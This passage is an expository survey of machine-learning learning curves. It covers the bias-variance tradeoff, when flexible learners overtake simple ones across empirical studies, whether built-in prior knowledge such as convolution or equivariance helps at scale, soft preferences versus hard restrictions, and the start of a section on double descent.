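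Counting noise as bias does little harm when someone is deciding whether to label more images and wants to know how far the error will fall, because more data removes neither noise nor a fixed learner's limiting bias. But they can't use the combined figure to judge whether a different learner would do better.

For ensembles, the researchers used a simpler estimate of the lowest achievable error, the share of examples that the ensemble misclassified after every training set. They then fitted a curve of the form

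$$\text{error} = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \text{floor}$$

to the error rates observed between 100 and 1,000 examples, where the floor is that share and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants chosen to fit the data. In the two cases they illustrate, one with CD images and one with artificial images, the final error was within one standard deviation of the prediction.

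## Do flexible learners overtake simple ones in practice?

Flexible learners often overtake simple ones, but not on every problem. In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) compared logistic regression, the simple learner, with tree induction, the flexible one, on 36 data sets. As the training set grew, the flexible learner moved ahead on 11 of them and the simple learner on four. On nearly all the rest, one learner led throughout or neither was clearly better at the end.

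In Webb and colleagues' experiment on the Adult dataset, naive Bayes fell from first place to last within one family of learners as the sample grew. Comparisons of less closely related learners cover many more problems, but most report only accuracy, so they test the bias argument indirectly.

### Two learners with the same model class

Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability. It chooses the weights to fit the labels directly, whereas naive Bayes estimates how often each input value occurs within each class and treats the inputs as independent. With two classes and yes-or-no inputs, naive Bayes also predicts the label from a weighted sum, so the two learners have the same model class and differ in how they choose a model from it.

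Ng and Jordan (2001) compared the learning curves of logistic regression and naive Bayes in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best weighted sum for the task, provided that it minimises the number of training errors. Naive Bayes may settle on a worse one if the inputs are not independent, so its error levels off at or above that of logistic regression. Any gap between them is bias but not approximation error, because both methods choose from the same class of predictors, which contains the better one.

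Naive Bayes may get close to its limit much sooner, however. It estimates each frequency separately, so extra inputs do not leave fewer examples for each estimate. With $d$ inputs and two classes there are $2d$ frequencies to estimate. A standard bound on the error of a frequency implies that

$$m = \frac{\ln(4d/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

examples of each class are enough to bring all of them within $\varepsilon$ of their true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 335 examples of each class with 10 inputs and 565 with 1,000. The corresponding guarantee for logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly in proportion to $d$, so it would need about 100 times as many.

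Accurate frequencies do not guarantee accurate labels, because small errors in a thousand terms can add up. Ng and Jordan therefore also require that the total evidence clearly favor one class in most cases. This holds if, for example, a fixed share of the inputs is informative and the inputs really are independent within each class.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 data sets from the UCI repository, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes usually did better at first, and logistic regression then caught up or overtook it. In a few cases, mostly on small data sets, logistic regression never caught up. Ng and Jordan suggest that these data sets had too few training examples for it to do so. That may be right, but one could give the same explanation whenever logistic regression fails to catch up.

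Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, ran further experiments on real and simulated data and were less convinced that the two phases occur reliably. Ng and Jordan's comparison also used logistic regression without regularisation, a way of limiting the weights to reduce variance. They acknowledge that regularisation often improves logistic regression in practice. It would help most on small samples, where naive Bayes had its advantage.

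### Logistic regression against decision trees

Decision trees are more flexible than logistic regression because they add leaves as data accumulate. Perlich and colleagues compared logistic regression with unpruned C4.5 trees, used both singly and in averages of ten, on two-class problems from real applications. Depending on the problem, the largest training set had between 320 and 1.2 million examples. They repeated each comparison ten times and counted a difference only if it was large relative to the variation between repetitions.

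| Result as the training set grew | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Trees moved ahead | 11 |
| Trees led throughout | 9 |
| Logistic regression led throughout | 5 |
| Logistic regression moved ahead | 4 |
| No clear difference at the largest size | 6 |
| Trees moved ahead on accuracy only | 1 |

On Adult, in the last row, trees became more accurate than logistic regression at around 10,000 training examples. At 40,000 examples, they had still not overtaken it on the study's other measure, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. On every data set where trees overtook logistic regression, they did so on accuracy no later than on this ranking score. This is to be expected, because a classifier can assign the right label even when its probability estimate is poor.

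The shapes of the curves fit the bias argument as well as the crossings do. In nearly every case, logistic regression had levelled off or was clearly levelling off by the largest training set, while the trees' ranking scores were almost always still improving.

Trees also had more variance for averaging to reduce. Averaging ten trees gave higher accuracy than a single tree on 16 data sets and lower accuracy on two. Averaging ten logistic regressions consistently made the predictions worse. Each of the ten was trained on only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and Perlich and colleagues argue that logistic regression has too little variance for averaging to make up for the missing examples.

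The four crossings in the other direction need a different explanation. Logistic regression can also have high variance when it has many coefficients and few examples. One of the four data sets, a survey about internet shopping, required 78 coefficients, and a version of logistic regression that shrinks the weights did better than the plain version on small samples. On another, about the reputation of firms, a version that discards some inputs was clearly better than the plain one up to at least 1,000 examples. Plain logistic regression probably started behind on these two problems because of variance that later disappeared.

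To show how much a single sample size can mislead, Perlich and colleagues chose the size on each learning curve that most favoured one learner. With sizes that favoured trees, trees were more accurate on 22 data sets and less accurate on one. With the same learners and data sets, but sizes that favoured logistic regression, trees were more accurate on eight and less accurate on 14.

In an influential 2000 comparison by Lim, Loh and Shih, logistic regression made 7% fewer errors than C4.5 on average. The comparison's training sets averaged 900 examples, while the largest training sets in the 2003 study had a median size of 12,800.

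### Why the strength of the signal matters

The winner also depended on how well the inputs separate the two classes. Perlich and colleagues measured this by the best ranking score that any of their learners achieved on a data set, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They set aside three data sets on which every learner was nearly perfect.

Trees were more accurate at the largest training-set size on 18 of the 20 data sets with a best score of at least 0.85. (The paper reports 19 of 21, but its table lists only 20 such data sets.) Another 13 data sets had a best score of 0.8 or lower. Three of those showed no clear difference. Logistic regression was more accurate on six of the other ten and less accurate on two.

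This agrees with the crossover formula, in which more noise means a flexible learner needs more data to overtake a simple one. The study's largest data set, which contains patent records, also fits this pattern. Its best score was only 0.75, yet trees overtook logistic regression once the training set passed 100,000 examples. With less data, it would have looked like another noisy problem that suits a linear model.

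The measure of signal strength depends on the result, though. If a data set has a pattern that only trees can find, the trees raise its best score and so move it into the group where trees win. The score also tends to rise with more data. So part of the relationship between signal strength and the winner may come from how the study measured signal strength.

Perlich and colleagues discuss a 1998 study by Ennis and colleagues in which logistic regression beat decision trees on a medical data set with 27,220 training examples. The best ranking score was 0.82. Ennis and colleagues suspected that flexible methods are most useful in engineering and physical science, and less useful in studies of people, where the signal is often weak. They drew no learning curves, so it is unclear whether the trees would have won with more patients. In the 2003 study, logistic regression led throughout on the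 diabetes data, which had only 320 training examples.

### A billion words of text

Few problems come with enough labelled examples to follow a learning curve very far. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, found one that needs no hand labelling. The learner uses the surrounding text to choose between words that people confuse, such as *then* and *than*, and any well-edited document already contains the right answers.

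At the time, researchers usually compared learners on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words and trained four learners on growing portions of them. One was naive Bayes. Two others, the perceptron and winnow, adjust the weights of a weighted sum whenever they make a mistake. The fourth stored which word had appeared between each pair of surrounding words. Banko and Brill averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words.

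All four learners were still improving at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text brought a roughly similar gain. For *then* and *than*, accuracy rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion. For *among* and *between*, it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Banko and Brill concluded that the field should consider spending less on new algorithms and more on larger collections of text.

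Naive Bayes kept improving for much longer than its strong assumptions might suggest. A larger body of text contains more distinct words and phrases, so these learners had more weights or stored cases to work with as the data grew. Winnow and the memory-based learner took up steadily more space. The model class was therefore not fixed, as the argument about bias assumes it is.

Variance may not have vanished either. A word that occurs once in 50 million words gives a learner only 20 examples in a billion. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a reply to Banko and Brill, tracked estimates of word frequencies as a collection grew to a billion words. Many estimates stabilized, but some did not.

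The learners did become more alike, however. When one of two learners chose the wrong word, the other was right 26% of the time with a million words of training data, but only 16% with a billion. Combining three of the learners by voting improved accuracy on very small collections, made little difference beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest. Random differences between learners seem to have mattered less as the data grew. The learners shared more of their remaining errors, perhaps because the three in the vote all used the same features of the text.

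### Forecasting with short and long series

In 2018, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues reported that simple statistical methods forecast better than machine learning on 1,045 monthly time series. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares suspected that the series were too short. The series averaged 118 observations, and none had more than 144.

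Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the comparison with 90 series of 1,000 observations each, from fields including health care, physics and economics. They tested five statistical methods, such as exponential smoothing, which predicts from a weighted average of past values with the most weight on recent ones. They also tested five machine-learning methods, including random forests. They trained each method on the first 18 observations and had it predict the next one, then trained it on 19 and had it predict the one after, and so on to the end. At each step they ranked the ten methods by error and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

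Cerqueira and colleagues found that statistical methods ranked better on small samples, as Makridakis and colleagues had, and that machine-learning methods ranked better as the samples grew. Cerqueira's team tuned the machine-learning methods on validation data, so poor default settings probably don't explain why those methods ranked lower on small samples.

The machine-learning methods also had a harder start because they used the previous ten values of the series as inputs, so the first 18 observations gave them only eight training examples. The two groups do not quite correspond to simple and flexible learners, because one of the five machine-learning methods was a regularised linear regression. Average ranks show which method did better but not by how much.

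### Benchmarks that favour low variance

Researchers who classify time series, for instance by recognising a whale call in a recording, have mostly tested their methods on two archives, whose median training sets have only 217 and 255 examples. Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monash Scalable Time Series Evaluation Repository* that relying on such small datasets has rewarded methods that reduce variance and held back those that reduce bias. Brain and Webb had already made the same argument about classifiers in general, and Webb is also a co-author of this paper.

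Their new collection, MONSTER, has 29 data sets with between 10,299 and 59,268,823 series. On one of them, a satellite record of French farmland with 5.9 million series, they compared two small neural networks. Both slide short patterns along a series and record how well each pattern matches. The low-variance network has one layer of 100 fixed random patterns, so it learns only how to weigh the matches. The low-bias network has two layers of 100 patterns each and learns the patterns too. The low-variance network made fewer errors with small training sets, and the low-bias network made fewer with large ones. Dempster and colleagues caution that learning curves like these also depend on how well each learner's assumptions suit the task.

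Their results for seven established methods over all 29 data sets are more mixed.

| Learner | Type | Mean error rate | Data sets on which it beat Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quant | Trees on summaries of each series | 0.1880 | 21 |
| ConvTran | Neural network | 0.1954 | 23 |
| H-InceptionTime | Five neural networks combined | 0.1970 | 24 |
| Hydra | Linear model on random patterns | 0.2265 | – |
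| TempCNN | Neural network | 0.2527 | 17 |
| Extremely randomised trees | Trees on the raw series | 0.2741 | 14 |
| FCN | Neural network | 0.2881 | 13 |

Quant has the lowest mean error rate, but ConvTran beats Quant on 16 of the 29 data sets and H-InceptionTime beats it on 17. Neither margin is statistically significant. Quant is also a flexible learner, with trees that had a median of about 379,000 leaves on a data set of traffic counts, so its low mean error is not evidence against flexibility.

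Hydra is a better test of the argument. Its random patterns are fixed, and it fits only a regularised linear model to them, so it resembles the low-variance network in the first experiment. On these large data sets it did clearly worse than the two best neural networks, but it had a lower mean error rate than the other two, which did badly on sound recordings. Dempster and colleagues suspect that those two networks process too short a stretch of a recording at a time. If so, the limitation is a form of bias, even though the networks have at least hundreds of thousands of adjustable weights.

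Some of these data sets are also smaller than they look. One has 12,289 two-second recordings of brain activity, but they come from 13 people, and consecutive recordings share seven eighths of their measurements. The learner is tested on people it has not seen, so the number of people probably limits its accuracy more than the number of recordings does.

### Tables of data and pretrained models

For years, gradient boosting was the strongest flexible learner on ordinary tables of data. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets, selected from 1,053 candidates, in about 25 million training runs. In its tests, recent neural networks matched or beat boosted trees, and so did pretrained models on small data sets.

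A pretrained table model is a large neural network that has already learned from many other tables. Given a new table, it reads the training examples as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without adjusting its weights. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) continues a series whose first paper was about small classification problems. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) uses the same 51 data sets and covers a newer model in the series, TabPFN-2.6, along with pretrained models from other series, such as TabICLv2.

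The success of pretrained networks on small tables weakens the rule that flexible learners need large training sets. Such a network can represent very complicated patterns, but its earlier training biases it strongly toward some of them. In Dietterich and Kong's terms, it has a weak absolute bias and a strong relative one. If the favored patterns suit the new table, the variance can be low even with few examples, and a simpler learner may not do better even at that stage.

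*TabArena* covers small and medium-sized tables and leaves very small and large ones for later versions. An overall ranking on such tables can't show whether boosted trees or networks gain more from additional rows.

### How often do learning curves misbehave?

The idea of one learner overtaking another suggests two smooth, falling error curves that cross once. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) checked how often real curves look like that. They trained 28 learners on up to 265 classification data sets, starting with 16 examples and enlarging the training set by about 9% at each step, using 25 different splits of the data.

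The study counts a learning curve as ill-behaved if the error rate rises significantly at some point, or if progress speeds up significantly when it should be slowing down. On 72 carefully selected data sets, 14.3% of the curves were ill-behaved. In 7.1% of the curves, the error rate rose and had not recovered by the largest training set, a pattern called dipping. In 4.4%, it rose to a peak and then fell again. The test can produce up to 5% false alarms, so chance could explain the peaks alone but not the total.

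A few learners accounted for most of the trouble, as these shares from the full collection show.

| Learner | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 24.9% |
| Neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

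Gaussian naive Bayes assumes that each input follows a bell curve within each class. On the 72 selected data sets, 19% of its learning curves dipped. One would expect this if shrinking variance made a learner with wrong assumptions settle on the wrong label for many inputs. But Yan and colleagues consider the causes an open question, and a curve that dips might recover with more data.

Some of the neural network's peaks came from the way the software split the training examples into batches. At certain training-set sizes, the last batch contained only one example or a handful, which disturbed the fitting. Putting all the inputs on a common scale removed these peaks and reduced the network's share of ill-behaved curves on the 72 data sets from 29% to 7%.

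Yan and colleagues also tested whether crossings affect the choice of learner. A common shortcut, successive halving, trains every candidate on a small sample, discards the worst, and repeats with more data until one is left. They applied it to five learners whose curves seldom cross and to five whose curves cross often. It almost always picked the best or second-best learner in the first group, but did so less often in the second, because a learner that is best on the full data set can do badly in an early round.

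All the learners ran with default settings, so the figures are weak evidence about learners tuned at every sample size. Curves with peaks can also cross for reasons unrelated to flexibility, because a learner may fall behind near its peak and regain the lead with slightly more data.

### What a crossing can establish

Several things besides bias and variance can make two curves cross, including tuning. A setting that suits 100,000 examples may be far too permissive for 500, and a flexible learner with one fixed setting will then look worse on small samples than it needs to. Perlich and colleagues used C4.5's default rule for when to stop splitting, but their conclusions held when they tried other values on one large, noisy data set.

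Computing effort can change with the amount of data too. In the satellite experiment, Dempster and colleagues trained both networks for 500 passes through the training set at every size. If the batches stayed the same size, a training set ten times as large meant ten times as many weight updates, which may have helped the larger network more. When time is short, a learner may instead get too little training. In their comparison of established methods, Dempster and colleagues limited training to about a day for each split, or to one pass if that took longer. All the neural networks did poorly on the same satellite data while the tree-based learners did not, and the time limit may be part of the reason.

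Curves that do not cross are also hard to interpret. Perlich and colleagues began each curve at about five examples per coefficient, which is more than 2,000 examples for the patent records. The curves may have crossed before that point on data sets where trees always led, and may cross beyond the available data where logistic regression did. In 1996, Ron Kohavi compared naive Bayes with C4.5 on nine data sets and found that the same learner led at every size on all but one. He judged that most of the curves would not cross even with much more data.

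Simulations can rule out some of these explanations. In 1997, Domingos and Pazzani designed artificial data on which a rule learner had no bias. Naive Bayes still did better on small training sets, and the rule learner overtook it on large ones. Because the rule learner had no bias, its early disadvantage must have come from variance.

We can learn only the ratio in the crossover formula, the extra variance divided by the bias removed, from even a clear crossing. A pair of learners that differ slightly in both variance and bias can cross at the same point as a pair that differ greatly.

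The error rate at which a curve levels off is more informative. Suppose the simple learner's error rate has stopped falling at 15%, and the flexible learner reaches 10% on the same test cases. Noise can account for at most 10%, so at least five percentage points of the simple learner's error are avoidable, but more data of the same kind won't remove them. Perlich and colleagues found this pattern when the learner had to tell vowels from consonants in images of letters. Logistic regression soon levelled off, while the trees kept improving and became far more accurate.

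## Does building in prior knowledge hurt when data is plentiful?

Prior knowledge does lasting harm only if it is wrong. Logistic regression stopped improving on the letter images as data grew because no weighted sum of the inputs separates vowels from consonants well. If the true boundary had been given by a weighted sum, restricting the model to weighted sums would have reduced variance at every sample size without adding bias.

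### Strength and correctness

Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, takes two properties of an inductive bias from earlier work by Paul Utgoff. A strong bias narrows the learner's choice to relatively few predictors, and a correct bias lets it choose the right one. Turney calculates the effect of both on a simple learner that guesses a yes-or-no answer after seeing one training label, which is wrong with probability $p$. The learner gives a built-in answer with probability $s$, the strength of its bias, and otherwise copies the label. Its chance of error $q$ is $(1-s)p$ if the built-in answer is right and $s + (1-s)p$ if it is wrong. The squared bias is $q^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, as under Kohavi and Wolpert's definitions. With $p = 0.1$, this gives the following:

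| Strength of bias | Built-in answer | Squared bias | Variance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | 0.010 | 0.090 | 10% |
| 0.5 | Right | 0.003 | 0.048 | 5% |
| 0.5 | Wrong | 0.303 | 0.248 | 55% |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Now suppose the learner sees many labels for the same question and copies the majority. As labels accumulate, the majority becomes almost always right, so $p$ tends to zero. The error rate then tends to zero if the built-in answer is right, however strong the bias, and to $s$ if the built-in answer is wrong.

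The same holds for regression. Suppose the target has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. A sixth-degree polynomial has seven coefficients, and the three on odd powers of $x$ have true values of zero. Leaving them out reduces the variance from about $7\sigma^2/n$ to $4\sigma^2/n$ without adding bias. The reduction shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but the restricted learner always has four sevenths of the full polynomial's excess error. If the target is instead $x + 0.3x^2$, with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1, the restriction removes the term $x$, so the error cannot fall below 1/3.

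A true assumption could also make the error fall at a faster rate. The kernel smoother's error falls as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, so knowledge that lowers the number of relevant inputs $d$ reduces the error by a larger factor as data accumulate.

### Images: convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

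Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained vision transformers on labelled image collections of increasing size and adapted them to ImageNet, a standard recognition task with 1,000 classes. One of their larger transformers reached 76.5% accuracy after training on 1.3 million images, 85.2% after 14 million and 87.1% after 303 million. ResNets, a type of convolutional network, did better with 1.3 million images, but the transformers overtook them on the larger collections. In a second experiment, which used random subsets of the largest collection, a small transformer did much worse than a comparable ResNet when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when both were trained on 90 million or more.

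Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". But they used the same training settings for every subset, without extra regularisation on the small ones, so better tuning might have moved the crossover point. Better convolutional networks than the ResNets they tested also soon appeared. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that a redesigned convolutional network matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size after training on a large dataset.

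Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to about 4 billion images in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets and compared their results with published results for transformers, estimating how long each model would take to train on the same Google chips.

| Network | Type | Training, in core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
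| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3–90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The early levelling-off of the ResNets was therefore not a limit of convolution in general. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the transformers had trained on about 3 billion images and the NFNets were optimised for these chips. Even so, a large disadvantage from convolution should have been visible at this scale. The network described in *CoAtNet* (2021), which combines convolution with attention (the transformer's way of exchanging information between patches), also performed well, reaching 90.88% after training on the 3-billion-image collection.

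The assumptions behind convolution probably do little harm because they are nearly true of photographs. Transformers learn something similar when they have enough data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their trained networks had recovered the rows and columns of the image, and that some early layers combined information mostly from nearby patches. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites evidence that trained vision transformers can respond even more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do. Convolutional networks satisfy their constraint only approximately in practice, because reducing an image's resolution inside the network introduces distortions.

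### Physics: does the benefit of symmetry shrink with scale?

Some physical symmetries are exact, which makes them a better test of the effect of building in correct knowledge. If we rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network $f$ has this property by design, so $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$ for every rotation $g$. An ordinary network has to learn the property from examples.

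Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one on simulated collisions between solid objects. Each network saw the objects at two moments and predicted their positions at a third. With effectively unlimited data and training budgets of $C$ arithmetic operations, the best achievable losses were about

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

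The equivariant network had roughly half the loss across the tested range of $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. Taken literally, the formulas imply that its advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to 1.8 over this range and disappears near $10^{27}$ operations. But the confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap, so the data are also compatible with a constant advantage.

By the first formula, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. The equivariant network therefore has a large advantage, although slower software could offset much of it. Brehmer and colleagues report that one network could take up to ten times as long to train as another with the same nominal budget.

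When Brehmer and colleagues limited the number of distinct training examples, the equivariant network's lead grew. They closed the gap with data augmentation, training on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the examples, but this took thousands of passes through the data. Augmentation provides the same knowledge through the examples instead of the network's design. Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of some prominent models of proteins and molecules had found no benefit from equivariant designs and chose augmentation instead.

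In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of building in prior knowledge grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. For each kind, loss fell approximately as a power of the amount of data or computation, so a larger exponent means a faster fall.

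| Network | Equivariant | Data exponent | Computation exponent | Fall in loss with 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No | 0.31 | 0.142 | 2.7-fold |
| EGNN | Yes | 0.39 | 0.173 | 3.3-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Yes | 0.50 | 0.255 | 5.8-fold |
| eSEN | Yes | 0.75 | 0.403 | 16-fold |

The ranking was similar when they measured training hours on identical hardware, so the advantage does not depend on counting only arithmetic operations.

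Symmetry alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Describing the positions of 20 atoms takes 60 numbers, and ignoring rotations removes only three. In the kernel smoother's formula, going from 60 inputs to 57 would raise the exponent by about 5%, whereas the data exponent here more than doubled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that reducing the number of dimensions does not seem enough to explain the result, and they call for a theory that does.

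The three equivariant networks build in the same rotational symmetry but differ in how much geometric detail they can represent, and their exponents differ greatly. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let eSEN represent finer detail without changing its symmetry, its loss fell faster with computation. Part of the growing advantage therefore probably comes from greater flexibility within the set of physically possible predictors. Comparing the unconstrained network with EGNN tests symmetry itself more directly, and the computation exponent rose only from 0.142 to 0.173.

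Both studies used little compute by the standards of large language models, and they tested different tasks and designs. But no ordinary network in either study caught up with the best equivariant one given the same amount of compute.

### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case against building in human knowledge. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually work as if computing power were fixed, which would leave human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had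 tried to encode human understanding of the game.

This argument is about computation and the bias argument is about data, but both imply that roughly correct knowledge can help when computation or data is scarce and hurt when it is plentiful. A rule of thumb about strong chess positions helps a program that can look only a few moves ahead, but may mislead one that can search much further. The rules of chess are also human knowledge, but they are exactly right, and a search program needs them built in.

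Ngo and Ravanbakhsh challenge the essay directly, arguing that developers should not leave a network to discover fundamental symmetries, especially at large scale. Brehmer and colleagues suggest a reason. If learning narrows down the possible predictors, a network that starts with only the symmetric ones may need fewer training steps to reach a good one. Their results support this for exact symmetries, which are a small part of what experts might want to build in.

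Smith and colleagues say their work on images "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But their results don't support the essay's lesson if it means that the design with fewer built-in assumptions eventually performs better.

### Preferences instead of restrictions

A relative bias ranks predictors instead of restricting which ones the learner can choose. Turney suggests measuring its strength by the number of training examples needed to overcome it.

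A third learner could join the line and the quadratic from the earlier example, whose target was $x + 0.3x^2$. It also fits a quadratic, but with a penalty proportional to the square of the coefficient on $x^2$. The penalty multiplies the estimate by about $n/(n+m)$, where $m$ measures its strength in examples. Leaving out the error of about $2/n$ that all three learners share, the excess error is

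$$\frac{0.008\,m^2 + n}{(n+m)^2}.$$

With no penalty, the error is $1/n$, and with an infinite penalty it is 0.008, the line's squared bias. The best penalty is $m = 125$ at every sample size, which gives an error of $1/(n+125)$.

| Training examples | Line | Quadratic | Quadratic with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0080 | 0.0100 | 0.0044 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.0080 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |

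The penalised learner never does worse than either of the others, and it need not change as data accumulate. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a learner need not, in principle, depend on how many examples we have collected, because our beliefs about what kind of process produced the data normally don't. Wilson goes further and calls hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable.

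Both papers use a bound on the error rate to explain why a very large model class need not overfit. Before seeing the data, assign each predictor $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \le \text{training error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound depends on the weight of the chosen predictor, not on the size of the class as the bound based on VC dimension does. Suppose a predictor that takes $b$ bits to describe has weight $2^{-b}$, and $\delta$ is 0.05. With 10,000 examples, the bound's last term is 0.06 for a 100-bit predictor and 0.59 for a 10,000-bit one. With a million examples, the term for the 10,000-bit predictor also falls to 0.06, so the learner can choose a more complicated predictor with the same weights.

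### Can one learner serve small and large data sets?

Wilson tested the idea by fitting polynomials to three simulated problems of varying complexity. One learner used second-degree polynomials, another fifteenth-degree ones, and a third fifteenth-degree ones with a penalty that increased with the power of $x$. Across 100 fits, the penalised learner did at least as well as the others at every training-set size. Goldblum and colleagues report a similar result with a slightly different penalty.

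These experiments show that such a learner can exist, but they leave out the difficulty of choosing the preference. The best penalty in the quadratic example depends on the noise and the true coefficient, which nobody knows in advance. With 1,000 examples, a penalty 100 times too strong would make the error from the $x^2$ term 0.0069, about seven times that of the plain quadratic. Unlike the error from a false restriction, this error would eventually vanish with more data, but that could take a very large training set.

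Goldblum and colleagues also combined two image networks. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, did better on the small CIFAR data sets, and a vision transformer did better on ImageNet. Their combined learner used

$$c \times \text{transformer output} + (1-c) \times \text{GoogLeNet output},$$

with a penalty on $c^2$ that favoured GoogLeNet. It did well on both the small and the large data sets.

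This is weaker evidence than the polynomial experiments. The data sets differ in content as well as size, and the learner has to train both networks. GoogLeNet was also an old design by then. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' experiments, newer convolutional networks beat transformers trained only on ImageNet, so one such network might have done well on all of these data sets on its own.

Evidence is mixed on whether a soft preference can replace an exact symmetry. Wilson describes residual pathway priors, which turn a hard constraint on a network into a preference. On molecules, this method worked about as well as a fully constrained network, and it did much better when a symmetry was only approximate or absent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had less success when they trained their unconstrained network with an extra penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. The penalty slightly improved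 the data exponent but left the computation exponent at about 0.14, and each training step took six times as much computation.

Residual pathway priors start with a symmetric network built in and let the learner depart from it, whereas the penalty starts with an ordinary network and only encourages it to become symmetric. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested just one kind of penalty, so others may work better.

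Goldblum and colleagues found that language models assign much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and that even untrained networks favour simple, repetitive sequences. They argue that real data sets tend to be simple in the same sense, which would let one learner do well on many problems. However, *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the preference for simplicity depends on components such as the activation function (the rule that converts a unit's input into its output) and is not inherent to neural networks. Developers therefore build in an assumption about the data when they choose those components.

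## Can more data raise variance?

More data can raise variance when a learner has more adjustable parameters than training examples. The argument that bias comes to dominate depends on variance falling roughly as $V/n$. For least squares, this holds only when $n$ is well above the number of coefficients. Many neural networks have more parameters than examples and can fit their training sets exactly, so they may start far outside that range.

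### The peak in test error

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained models of increasing size on 10,000 handwritten digits. Each model was a weighted sum of random features, which are fixed, randomly chosen functions of the image. As the number of features grew, test error first fell and then rose, as the usual tradeoff implies. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit the training set and was useless for recognising new digits. With still more features, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent and called the point where training error reaches zero the interpolation threshold. Wilson traces the pattern back about three decades, to work by Manfred Opper.

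They attribute the second descent to an inductive bias. Beyond the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the training set exactly, and the learner uses the one with the smallest weights. Adding features increases the number of exact fits, so the learner can find a smoother one. In an example with ten data points, the size of the weight vector fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000.

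For a neural network that chooses among several classes, the threshold came when the number of parameters roughly equaled the number of examples times the number of classes. With 4,000 digits and ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. ImageNet has about a million images and a thousand classes, so a network might need a billion parameters to reach the threshold, more than many image networks had at the time. The same network can therefore be above the threshold on a small data set and below it on a large one.

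### Least squares with more inputs than examples

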